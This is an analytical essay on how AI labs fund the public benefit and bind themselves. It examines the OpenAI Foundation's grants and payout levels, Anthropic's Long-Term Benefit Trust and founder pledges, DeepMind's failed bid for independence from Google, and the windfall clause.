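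The comparison is a little unfair, because the shares arrived only at the end of October. Until then the nonprofit had little to give. Beaty (2026) reports in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* that the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when OpenAI set up its for-profit arm. OpenAI listed $2.6 million in grants on its tax return for 2023. In 2024 the nonprofit granted $7.6 million and took in $4,433 in donations.

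Grants have grown quickly since. In March 2026, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) said the Foundation expected to invest "at least $1 billion" over the following year. The New York Times obtained the Foundation's new tax filing and reported on it at the start of December. According to a Chinese summary of the news, 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and has paid out several hundred million. Counting approved grants, it met its target about four months early, though it has not yet paid out that much.

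The largest sums it has announced in 2026 are these:

| Announced | Purpose | Amount | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Alzheimer's research using AI | about $100m | Research institutions |
| Spring | Jobs and "economic futures" | $250m | An initial commitment to the programme |
| June | AI resilience: biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, children | over $130m | Grants still being finalised in June |
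| June | People-First AI Fund, rest of the 2025 money | $9.5m | US health and journalism groups |
| August | Hepatitis C care | $100m | A US health coalition, starting in four states |
| September | Open datasets for medical research | over $125m | Nonprofits and universities |
| October | People-First AI Fund, 2026 | $50m | 163 US nonprofits |
| October | AI for city services, with the Rockefeller Foundation | $50m | Open to cities worldwide |

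These come to about $815 million, although the Rockefeller Foundation may be supplying part of the last sum. Money can take a long time to reach recipients after it is announced. According to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Cities Deliver*, cities' partners had until 29 November to submit their first proposals, so residents cannot have seen better services yet.

### What a 5% payout would come to

American law requires most large grant-making foundations to distribute roughly 5% of their assets each year. For the OpenAI Foundation that would be:

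5% × $167bn ≈ $8.4bn a year

This is roughly $1 for each of the world's approximately 8.3 billion people. The $1 billion the Foundation has approved is 0.6% of its assets. It has also committed $25 billion to curing diseases and AI resilience, which is about three years of 5% payouts. But it has set no deadline, and at $1 billion a year it would take until about 2051 to pay the full amount.

The Foundation has a good reason for not paying $8.4 billion straight away: hardly any of its wealth is cash. OpenAI's shares don't trade on a stock exchange, and the company loses money, so it has no profits to pay out as dividends. To raise large sums, the Foundation has to sell shares privately, borrow against them, or wait for a stock market listing. Private sales seem possible, since investors bought $122 billion of new OpenAI shares in a single round this year, although they have been less eager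 since September.

Selling also means giving up later gains. Suppose the Foundation sells 5% of its remaining shares each year and the share price grows at a rate g. Then:

value next year = value this year × 0.95 × (1 + g)

The holding keeps its value if the share price rises by about 5.3% a year. At 10% a year, the Foundation would give away about $103 billion over ten years and still own $259 billion, compared with $433 billion if it sold nothing. If the price didn't change, it would give away $67 billion and have $100 billion left. In both cases, selling shares to fund its giving would leave it with about 60% of its original shares, and so a smaller claim on any dividends OpenAI later paid.

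The foundation's influence over OpenAI would shrink much less, because it could keep its Class N stock. It would have fewer votes if other shareholders tried to remove a director, but its own directors would have less charitable money at stake each time they considered delaying a model.

They would also be less exposed to a crash. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition plans to press the Foundation to diversify in case the AI bubble bursts, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion from September to November and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections. If OpenAI's value halved, the Foundation would lose the equivalent of ten years of 5% payouts.

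Taylor has defended the concentration on the grounds that the more OpenAI succeeds, the more the Foundation's stake will be worth. That works well for some causes. If AI companies become enormously profitable by replacing workers, the Foundation will be richest when those workers need help. But it works badly for AI resilience, because an accident that ruined OpenAI would also wipe out much of the money meant for dealing with accidents.

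### Why the 5% rule does not apply

Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, like a university or a food bank. American tax law treats a charity as a private foundation unless it qualifies for an exception, and a common one is having broad support from the public. When the Foundation received its shares, some commentators thought it had become a private foundation. It still qualifies as a public charity, according to the legal scholar Aprill, in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*

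Even a private foundation has until the end of the following year to make each year's payout, so the $41 million would not have broken the rule. The 2026 figure of $1 billion is the one to judge, and it is still less than an eighth of $8.4 billion.

Making the OpenAI Foundation a private foundation would force it to give more, but it could also weaken its control of OpenAI. Private foundations generally can't own more than 20% of a company's voting stock, including shares held by their insiders. The limit exists to stop wealthy families from using a charity to run the family business, but the OpenAI Foundation controls a business so that somebody with a charitable duty can stop a dangerous release. Congress could avoid this problem by applying the payout rule, but not the ownership limit, to very rich public charities.

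### Salamon's four failures

Lester Salamon, a scholar of nonprofits, argued in a 1987 article, *Of Market Failure, Voluntary Failure, and Third-Party Government*, that charity fails in four predictable ways: it raises too little money, favours particular groups, follows donors' preferences and relies on amateurs. He thought charities could personalise services better than governments, while governments were better at raising money and setting priorities democratically, so each should make up for the other's weaknesses.

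Salamon blamed the shortage of money partly on free riding. Everyone gains when a social problem goes away, whether or not they gave anything, so each donor is tempted to leave it to the others. The OpenAI Foundation doesn't have to persuade thousands of donors, and its assets are huge for a charity, but they are small relative to its mission. If it sold everything and divided the money equally among humanity, each person would get a single payment of about $20. If AI put a million people out of work, the foundation's $250 million for jobs and economic futures would come to $250 each.

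The Foundation's money can do much more good when it pays for something many people can use. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) explains that some valuable datasets never get made because no single institution has enough reason to pay for them. About 90% of drug candidates fail in clinical trials, often because nobody could predict how the body would absorb and distribute them. OpenADMET, a Foundation grantee, will measure these properties for many small molecules, publish the data, and hold competitions in which researchers predict results they haven't seen. Another grantee, CTD Commons, will try to acquire the regulatory files of abandoned drugs, which record animal tests, manufacturing details and letters from the regulator. A scientist in Nairobi could use both resources without asking OpenAI for access.

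Most recipients so far are American, though, which is Salamon's problem of favoured groups. Both rounds of the People-First AI Fund, $100 million in all, and the $100 million for hepatitis C went to organisations in the United States, which has only about 4% of the world's people. The World Health Organization estimates that about 50 million people have chronic hepatitis C, most of them in other countries. The Foundation can fairly point to its call for city projects and its work for smallholder farmers, and a new charity can more easily check up on groups close to home. But if this pattern lasts, a charity for all of humanity will need a better reason for it than convenience.

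Within the United States, the Foundation has funded a fairly wide range of groups. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that nearly 3,000 groups applied for the first round, and 208 of them, about one in 14, received grants in December 2025. The average grant was around $195,000. The 2026 recipients, listed in OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), include a legal aid office in Bakersfield, a jazz workshop in Nashville and a newsroom in Honolulu. They are in 35 states and Washington, D.C., so no groups in the other 15 states received grants in that round.

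### Whose preferences?

Salamon's third failure, paternalism, is harder to judge. The People-First grants are unrestricted, so recipients can spend them as they think best. PICO California, a network of religious and community groups, received $450,000 after a fairly light application, and its director told the Chronicle that the money came with no special limits on advocacy. This is less paternalistic than much foundation giving.

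In most of its larger programmes, the Foundation assumes that AI is part of the answer. Makanju, in *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy*, writes that the people closest to a problem should decide what needs solving and shape the solution. Yet two of the programme's three priorities are to use AI in essential services and to help civil society groups adopt it. So even if people can choose the problem, they have less freedom to choose a remedy that doesn't involve software.

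The hepatitis C grant shows how this could matter. Doctors have had a highly effective cure for over a decade, but two thirds of Americans with the disease remain untreated. Makanju suggests that AI could search patients' records for people who dropped out of care. This sounds useful, and the grant also pays for training, evaluation and local coordination. But once the software has found someone, a clinic still has to test them, prescribe the drug and get an insurer to pay for it. If a clinic is held back by a shortage of nurses, a longer list of patients won't help much. The grant does have a goal that outsiders can check. The coalition aims to "at least double" cure rates within two years, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Common Health Coalition secures $100M from OpenAI Foundation*.

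In 2025 OpenAI convened a commission of outsiders to advise on what its nonprofit should fund. Its members included the labour organiser Dolores Huerta and Robert Ross, who used to run the California Endowment. The commission held forums across California and recommended the $50 million community fund, which OpenAI created. It also called for more transparency and a clearer separation between OpenAI's charitable and commercial aims. Its advice wasn't binding, and it disbanded after its report, so its members have no formal role in overseeing the Foundation now.

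Amateurism is the least serious of the four worries. Jacob Trefethen, who runs the health programme, previously oversaw more than $500 million in grants at Coefficient Giving, a large American funder. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a cancer doctor on the board, was the Gates Foundation's chief executive for six years. The published reasons for the data grants seem to come from people who know the field. But in June 2026 the Foundation had no executive director, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), and it would need far more staff to spend $8.4 billion a year sensibly. This is a fair argument for building up to that amount over a few years, though it gets weaker each year.

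### Grants that could help OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is almost entirely OpenAI stock, is paying thousands of people to learn about AI. Catherine Bracy of TechEquity, a nonprofit that campaigns on technology and inequality, told the Chronicle that the foundation was "a glorified corporate social responsibility program", however much it spent.

The Foundation says its community grants are "product-agnostic", meaning that recipients may use OpenAI's products, a competitor's or none. It is also unlikely that the Foundation is simply buying customers, because even if all 163 recipients spent their entire $50 million on ChatGPT, this would be 0.1% of OpenAI's annualised revenue.

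A gift is harder to assess when it includes OpenAI's own technology. In January 2026 OpenAI and the Gates Foundation committed $50 million "in funding and technology" to support primary care at 1,000 African clinics, according to OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026). That is $50,000 per clinic, but much of that could be technology that costs OpenAI little to supply. A clinic that trains its nurses on one company's system may also find it hard to switch later. OpenAI itself announced the project, so it may not be a Foundation grant, but the Foundation has the right to free OpenAI technology and could offer similar packages.

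The more serious conflict is over research into harm. Families have sued AI companies, alleging that chatbots worsened mental health crises, and the Foundation is now funding research on how AI affects children. If a researcher found that ChatGPT was harming teenagers, the evidence could cost OpenAI money in court and reduce the value of the Foundation's shares. The Foundation might publish it anyway, and it says it aims to support independent tests of AI models. But a researcher hoping for a second grant could be cautious. When OpenAI offered $2 million for studies of AI harms in 2025, some critics called it "grantwashing" for this reason.

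Several people who run the Foundation's programmes came from OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, who leads the work on AI resilience, co-founded the company, Makanju was one of its vice-presidents, and the director of operations was an early employee. They know the technology well, and Zaremba has publicly urged rival labs to test each other's models. But the Foundation is asking an OpenAI co-founder to decide which AI risks to fund, and most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

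OpenAI's treatment of its critics has made other nonprofits more suspicious. During Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed several groups that had opposed its restructuring, including the San Francisco Foundation. It asked for internal messages about their organising and funding, and looked for links to Musk. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said in October 2025 that the company had good reason to ask who was funding the opposition and whether the groups were coordinating with Musk. A defendant may reasonably ask whether a rival is behind a campaign against it, but small nonprofits have few lawyers to help them answer a subpoena. Ross, who had served on the advisory commission, called the subpoenas "distressing".

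The OpenAI Foundation hasn't shut out all its critics, though. PICO California received $450,000 despite belonging to the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, and said it would remain a member and keep pressing for more grants. The Foundation would still be easier to trust if the people who run the company had no part in choosing grants on AI's harms.

The Chronicle compares the OpenAI Foundation with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, the Danish charity that controls the maker of Ozempic. Critics told the Chronicle that the Danish foundation has a fully independent board and pays out large, predictable sums every year. The board is less independent than the critics say, because the foundation's chair also became the drug company's chair in November 2025. The predictable payments are a better model for OpenAI, since they let hospitals and universities plan and make it harder for directors to cut grants when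 the company wants the money.

### Should a foundation have this much power?

Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, would ask why a democracy should allow the OpenAI Foundation so much power even if it chose its grants perfectly and had no conflicts of interest. In *Just Giving* (2018), he points out that a foundation that does badly has no customers or votes to lose, unlike a company or a politician. Its grantees are also unlikely to complain, because they want another grant.

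The public also helps pay for a foundation's choices through tax breaks. If an ordinary American corporation sold $10 billion of shares that had cost it almost nothing, it would owe about $2.1 billion in federal tax. The OpenAI Foundation would normally owe nothing on the same sale, so its 11 directors, rather than Congress, would decide how to spend that $2.1 billion.

The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings argues in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) that large gifts can put citizens in unequal relationships with donors, even when the gifts do good. Alabama may well be "very fortunate" to join the hepatitis C programme, as the head of its health department said. But if the state comes to rely on the money, part of its health policy will depend on what a foundation in San Francisco wants to fund, and people in Alabama can't vote the foundation out.

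Some of the Foundation's best grants also address problems that governments could solve. Dollar For, which received part of the $9.5 million in June, helps poor patients apply to have their hospital bills forgiven. It has cleared over $150 million of debt and hopes to use AI to reach $1 billion. A state legislature could get the same result by requiring hospitals to check who qualifies before sending a bill. Until one does, Dollar For leaves its patients much better off.

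Reich thinks foundations can justify their place in a democracy by funding long-term experiments. Politicians usually want results before the next election and companies want profits, while a foundation can back an idea for 20 years and accept that it may fail. Foundations can do this because they are free from both markets and elections, the same freedom that Reich treats as a problem in the first half of his argument. If an experiment works, voters and their governments can decide whether to adopt it.

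By that standard, the health data programme is a good use of the OpenAI Foundation's money, and the hepatitis C project could be one too. A bill before Congress, the Cure Hepatitis C Act of 2026, would set up a national strategy, and results from Alabama or Louisiana could show legislators which methods work. The case for grants to help nonprofits adopt AI is weaker, because companies already have strong reasons to pay for that experiment.

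Reich's argument also depends on foundations being patient, which may be harder for the OpenAI Foundation than for an ordinary endowment. If a 20-year research programme needs cash during a slump in OpenAI's share price, the foundation's directors will have to sell shares at a low price or cut the programme.

### What the Gates Foundation's record suggests

The Gates Foundation's record in global health supports both sides of this argument. In 1999 it pledged $750 million to help start Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for children in poorer countries. Vaccine makers had seen little profit in those countries, and governments had been slow to act together. Governments now provide most of Gavi's money, and the alliance says it has helped vaccinate more than a billion children. Gavi is a strong example of what Reich hopes foundations will do.

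The Gates Foundation has also shaped what scientists and officials work on. In a memo that The New York Times reported in 2008, Arata Kochi, then head of the World Health Organization's malaria programme, complained that so many leading researchers depended on Gates money that it was becoming hard to get independent reviews of their work. The foundation gives the WHO more than most governments do and earmarks most of it for particular projects, so it influences the agency's priorities without having a vote.

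Its grants had the same geographical bias as the OpenAI Foundation's do now. A 2009 study in *The Lancet* by McCoy and colleagues examined 1,094 global health grants worth $8.95 billion. About 40% of the money went to international bodies such as Gavi. Of the rest, 82% went to recipients in the United States. Many of those grants paid for research meant to help people elsewhere, so a recipient's location is a rough guide to who benefits, though a better one to who gets the jobs, the laboratories and the power to set the next research question.

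The Gates Foundation is subject to the 5% rule as a private foundation, and it spends well above that minimum. Its $9 billion budget for 2026 is more than a tenth of its endowment, which was about $77 billion at the end of 2024, and it plans to spend everything and close by 2045. The OpenAI Foundation has about twice those assets on paper and has approved spending equal to about a ninth of the Gates Foundation's 2026 budget.

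Bill Gates made his fortune before he became a full-time philanthropist, and his foundation doesn't control Microsoft. Kochi complained that a donor's views on malaria were too influential. If the OpenAI Foundation becomes as important to AI safety research as Gates is to malaria, the researchers who depend on it will be studying the products of the company that supplies its money.

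## Can a lab bind itself by trust, pledge or contract?

The OpenAI Foundation both oversees the company and funds public benefit, but Anthropic separates these jobs. Trustees with no financial stake elect most of Anthropic's directors, while the company, its founders and its staff provide the money it promises the public. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 and sold almost $120 billion of stock, so both arrangements now have to work in a company with public shareholders.

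### How the trust elects directors

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has places for five trustees. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it designed the trust to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) reports that the trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely.

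Before appointing anyone, they must notify the nominating committee of Anthropic's board. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally expects nominating committees to be independent, but Anthropic is using an exemption, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

Four trustees are in office. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke is a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard astrophysicist who joined in October 2026. Shah is the only one of the original five trustees still serving. Paul Christiano, another of the original five, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

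The trust's fifth seat has been empty since August, when the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left it to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Trustees own no Anthropic shares, but a trustee who hopes for a senior job there still has a reason to stay on good terms with management.

The trust owns a single special share, called Class T, which lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. Zinner notes that one of the four seats needs additional approval, so the trust may be able to fill only three on its own.

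For much of 2026, the trust did not have the board majority it was entitled to choose. In April it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, which gave it four directors. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trustees had the legal power to prevent this, but they left the seat empty for at least four months.

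### Who can overrule the trustees?

Anthropic set up the trust so that a supermajority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust's lawyers called this "a kind of failsafe" for investors. The required supermajority would grow over time, as the technology became more powerful.

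Anthropic didn't publish the percentage. If 60% of the shares were enough, a few big investors could threaten the trustees whenever they disagreed, but if it took 90%, almost any group of loyal shareholders could protect the trust. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised this problem. It also raised the problem that the lawyers' list of who could enforce the trust agreement included the company and stockholders who had held enough shares for long enough, but not the public the trust is meant to serve.

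The trust agreement was still secret three years later, just before the listing. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) called the trust opaque. loops asked Anthropic to publish the agreement because the public has an interest in knowing who governs such capable models.

The listing gave Anthropic's seven founders much more power. They now jointly hold one Class F share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. Issuing more stock can't dilute their 50.1%. Anthropic warned ordinary investors that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

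Anthropic also created a class of stock for employees, which votes only on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading of the share prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust is now well protected from Wall Street but not from the people who run Anthropic. They may guard the company's mission better than pension funds would, but the trust is a weaker check on management if management and its staff can remove it.

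The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have been in the group for 90 days. Anthropic's directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. The trust's share does not expire, so the trust should become more powerful as the founders leave. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic eventually, though he thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

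### Prices, access and profits at Anthropic

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust's share carries no right to profits and no vote on general matters. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise and choose directors who share their views.

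Suppose the trustees decide that public hospitals in poor countries should get Claude at cost. They couldn't order this themselves, so they would have to persuade their four directors or replace them with people who agree. Like OpenAI Group's directors, those four could put the hospitals ahead of shareholders but wouldn't have to, and the founders and employees might overrule trustees who pushed too hard. The trustees' influence over prices is about as indirect as the OpenAI Foundation's, although Anthropic's trustees have the advantage of not sitting on the company's board.

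The trust looks more useful against a takeover. Anthropic must notify it before certain major events, such as the transfer of a very capable model or of most of the company's shares, so that its directors have time to object. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, draws a comparison with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He argues that Twitter's directors, because of their duty to shareholders, would have had to accept so high an offer even if they had thought Musk was the wrong owner. A public benefit corporation's directors have more freedom to refuse.

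Pricing decisions come up far more often than takeovers, and Anthropic's other commitments push those decisions toward higher revenue. It has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing. Its suppliers hold mostly non-voting shares, but they also have contracts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie some of its funding to revenue targets. Zinner points out that having such rights doesn't mean any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. But a lab that needs to meet a revenue target will find it harder to give its product away, regardless of who elects its board.

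Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, says the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). The trust has not yet faced that test in public, and no one outside Anthropic has evidence that the trustees ever made the company give up a large sum of money.

### What Anthropic's founders and staff have pledged

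Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. Before the listing each held about 240 million shares, and the price closed at $88.91 on 20 November 2026:

240 million × $88.91 ≈ $21.3bn per founder

80% × 7 × $21.3bn ≈ $119bn

Each founder would keep around $4 billion. If they all carry out their pledges at that price, together they will give more than the Gates Foundation's endowment.

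Staff can also pledge shares to charity, which Anthropic matches, and about half of staff do so. In early job advertisements, Anthropic offered to match each donated share with three more, on up to half of an employee's stock. It later cut the match to one share for each share donated, on up to a quarter of an employee's stock. An early employee with $10 million of stock could therefore pledge $5 million and send $20 million to charity, while a later one with the same holding could pledge $2.5 million and send $5 million. The matching shares come from the company, so other shareholders bear part of the cost.

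In October 2026, Anthropic itself promised in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) to put 5% of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The fund's 846.8 million shares were worth about $75 billion at the November price. Anthropic suggested that it might make large donations to charities or pay particular groups directly, such as workers harmed by AI.

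Together, these promises cover roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). That would be about $300 billion. The founders' promises account for around 8% of the company and the fund for 5%, so staff pledges and matching shares presumably make up most of the remaining 7%.

The founders haven't published a list of recipients, which affects whether their pledge binds them. In some American states, a charity can sue for a definite sum if it was promised the money and relied on that promise. When someone promises to give most of their wealth to causes not yet chosen, no particular charity has such a claim.

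Other billionaires' records of keeping such pledges are not very encouraging. Signatories of the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched in 2010, promise to donate at least half their wealth, but the pledge is only a moral commitment. The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank, found in 2025 that just eight of 22 American signatories who had died had kept their promise. Anthropic's founders are young and have made a more demanding pledge at an earlier stage, so this record may not be a good guide to what they will do. They can also now sell shares on a public market, so they can't use the usual excuse for delay, that their shares are hard to sell.

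The staff's donations are more binding once an employee has transferred the shares. A gift to a charity, or to a donor-advised fund (an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants), is generally irrevocable.

The Public Benefit Fund is harder to classify. Anthropic set it up as a wholly owned company rather than a charity so that it could switch between forms of giving. This flexibility could help because charities face restrictions on giving money to individuals. But the rules that protect a charity's assets, even from its donors, don't automatically apply to a subsidiary. Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political giving, but otherwise the public mostly has to trust its board.

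### A pledge or an owning foundation?

The OpenAI Foundation already owns its shares, while the charities that Anthropic's founders will support mostly own nothing yet. The differences are easiest to see side by side:

| | Anthropic founders' pledge | Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate value | $119bn | $75bn | $167bn at the end of 2025 |
| Who holds the shares | Mostly the founders | Anthropic's own subsidiary | A charity |
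| Who could object if the money went elsewhere | Probably nobody in court | Perhaps large shareholders | The attorneys general |
| Power over the company | None for the recipients | None, as its shares have no vote | Appoints every director |

An owning foundation is clearly better if the main worry is that donors will change their minds. Its directors can spend the money badly or slowly, but they can't legally decide to keep it for themselves. Its shares also give it enough control to intervene in the business.

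Individual pledges also have advantages. Once Anthropic's founders donate shares to independent charities, those charities can sell the shares and spend the money without worrying about Anthropic's share price. Seven founders and many employees will also probably make different choices, so one board's mistake would matter less. A researcher studying AI's harms could approach several funders who have no role at the company.

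Anthropic's founders seem unlikely to give away control along with their money. Their Class F share lets them keep a majority of the general vote even if they donate nearly all their stock. Dario Amodei already votes the Anthropic shares that two charities hold, according to Rijo. So the pledges could make the founders some of the largest donors in history without giving anyone else a say in what Claude costs or who can use it.

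### DeepMind's attempt to become independent of Google

Anthropic's founders wrote the trust into its charter while they still controlled the company, and later investors bought shares knowing about the trust. DeepMind, the London lab that built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, tried something similar after it had sold itself.

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders asked for an ethics board as part of the deal. Google agreed to create one but never published its membership. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, because they thought a single corporation shouldn't control such a powerful technology. They told staff about the plan in 2017.

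They wanted DeepMind to become a company limited by guarantee, a British form without shareholders that many charities use. Google's parent, Alphabet, would keep paying for the research and get an exclusive licence to the results. In return, it would accept ethical limits, including a ban on using DeepMind's technology for weapons or surveillance.

Alphabet had a clear financial reason to hesitate. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion that the lab owed it. Under the proposal, Alphabet would have kept funding the lab while giving up ownership of it. DeepMind's leaders told staff in April 2021 that the talks had ended without a deal. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research team.

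The proposed ban on weapons and surveillance would have been part of an agreement between two separate organisations. Without that agreement, DeepMind had to rely on Google's own AI principles, which included a similar promise that Google could drop whenever it chose. Google removed the promise in February 2025.

A lab that wants to bind its future owners has to do so before they buy it. DeepMind's founders probably had their best chance to bind Google in 2014, when it still needed their consent to buy the company. Afterwards they could threaten to leave, but they had no shares to withhold and no other source of money on Google's scale.

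### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2019) suggests another way to make a commitment early. A company promises part of any windfall, meaning profits so large that it could make them only through an AI breakthrough that transformed the economy. It can make this promise while such profits still seem remote, and it pays nothing unless they arrive.

The clause measures profits against gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. This is better than a fixed dollar amount, which inflation and growth would gradually make easier to reach. The rate rises in bands, like income tax, so a higher rate applies only to the profits within its band. World output in 2025 was about $117 trillion, so a firm that earned 2% of it would make $2.34 trillion. Under the authors' illustrative schedule, it would owe:

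| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this band | Owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $117bn | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $1,053bn | $10.5bn |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1,170bn | $234bn |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The total is about $245 billion a year, or roughly $29 for each person in the world. The firm would still keep almost 90% of its profits. OpenAI's old profit cap was much stricter, since all profit above the cap would have gone to the nonprofit.

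A few companies already earn more than the lowest threshold. Alphabet made about $132 billion in profit in 2025, which is 0.11% of world output. If it had signed, it would have owed 1% of the $15 billion above the threshold, or $150 million. The chipmaker Nvidia made about $120 billion in the year to January 2026 and would have owed about $30 million.

The 0.1% threshold doesn't fit the paper's definition of a windfall very well. The oil company Saudi Aramco passed it in 2018 without any breakthrough in AI, earning $111 billion, or about 0.13% of world output. But this hardly matters in practice, because the rate in that band is so low. The clause only starts to require large payments when profits reach 1% of world output, and no company has come near that.

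The AI labs are still far below the lowest threshold. OpenAI made a large loss in 2025. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. At that rate, its adjusted operating profit would be about $7.4 billion a year, which would have to grow sixteenfold before Anthropic owed anything.

Directors can probably sign such a clause legally. Delaware allows companies to donate to charity, and American courts rarely second-guess directors who make an informed decision without a personal stake in it. A court would normally judge the decision by what the directors knew when they signed. At that point the windfall would be unlikely, but the company could benefit immediately, for example from a better reputation and happier staff.

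Shareholders might still argue that the company had promised an unreasonably large gift. In *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson* (1969), a Delaware court upheld a company's donation because it was reasonable, and used the limit on tax-deductible corporate gifts as a guide. That limit is now 10% of taxable income. A firm whose profits equal 2% of world output would owe slightly more than 10% of them, and one whose profits equal 10% would owe about 18%. Anthropic and OpenAI Group would find the promise easier to defend than an ordinary company would, because both are public benefit corporations.

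### Why sign, and would the promise hold?

*The Windfall Clause* argues that a company would sign because the promise has a low expected cost and earns goodwill from employees, the public and governments. If directors see a 1% chance that their company will earn 2% of world output in some future year, the expected cost for that year is about $2.4 billion, which a company worth over a trillion dollars could accept. Seger and colleagues also see signing as a way for labs to show they are serious about the common good.

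But this argument is most likely to persuade directors who don't expect a windfall. Labs that expect one, and tell their investors so, would give up something valuable by signing. Their investors might also object, as OpenAI's did to the profit cap. Signing would be easiest before a lab needs outside money, and the leading labs have all passed that point.

A lab that signs and then succeeds could move its best model into an affiliated company that hasn't signed, or pay its surplus to executives as bonuses so that it never appears as profit. A well-drafted clause would cover affiliates and require audited accounts. The low starting rate gives companies little reason to cheat at first, but the 20% and 50% rates would give them strong reasons to try. Governments struggle to stop multinationals from shifting profits even though they can send inspectors and impose fines, and a charity with a contract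 would have much weaker tools.

Profits can also end up outside the labs without any cheating. Nvidia has already passed the lowest threshold by selling chips to AI companies, while some of the labs that buy those chips lose money. If chipmakers and cloud companies keep most of the gains from AI, a clause that only labs signed will collect very little. And if labs compete by cutting prices, the gains go to their users, which is a good result, though a windfall clause would not count it.

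Renegotiation is a harder problem, because the company would probably want to change the deal just as it became valuable to everyone else. A promise that the board can revoke is worth little, so the proposal is to make the clause a binding contract. That requires another party, and a small charity facing a company that earns trillions might settle for a tenth of the money. A group of independent charities, each able to sue, would be harder to buy off, but they would still need a court that could make the world's richest company pay.

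A signatory might also worry about rivals that haven't signed. The paper argues fairly convincingly that this isn't a problem in the early years, because a clause that takes nothing until a company is enormously profitable can't slow its research. It could become one later. If two companies each made profits equal to 5% of world output, the signatory would owe 16% of its profits and its rival nothing, so the rival could spend more on chips. Labs could avoid this by agreeing that the clause takes effect only when their main competitors have signed too. But then each can wait for the others, and the public gets nothing if the winner is a company that refused.

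Even a company that paid willingly would need somewhere to send the money. The proposal specifies only that the money should benefit humanity broadly, with special attention to people harmed by the AI that produced the windfall. The $245 billion in the example is 27 times the Gates Foundation's 2026 budget. No existing charity could spend that much sensibly at short notice, and governments would disagree about which countries should come first.

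The Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that grew out of a Future of Life Institute project, began with the idea of an international institution that would receive contributions from AI companies and share them with people everywhere. This would give a company a recipient to name in a contract, but the institution would still depend on companies choosing to contribute. The Windfall Trust has increasingly worked on policies that only governments can carry out, such as taxes and public funds.

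A windfall clause would still have one advantage over a national tax, because a company can promise its money to people in any country. Congress would decide how to spend the revenue from an American tax, and would mostly fund programmes for Americans. Seger and colleagues give the gap between countries that lead in AI and those that lag behind as one reason for sharing profits.

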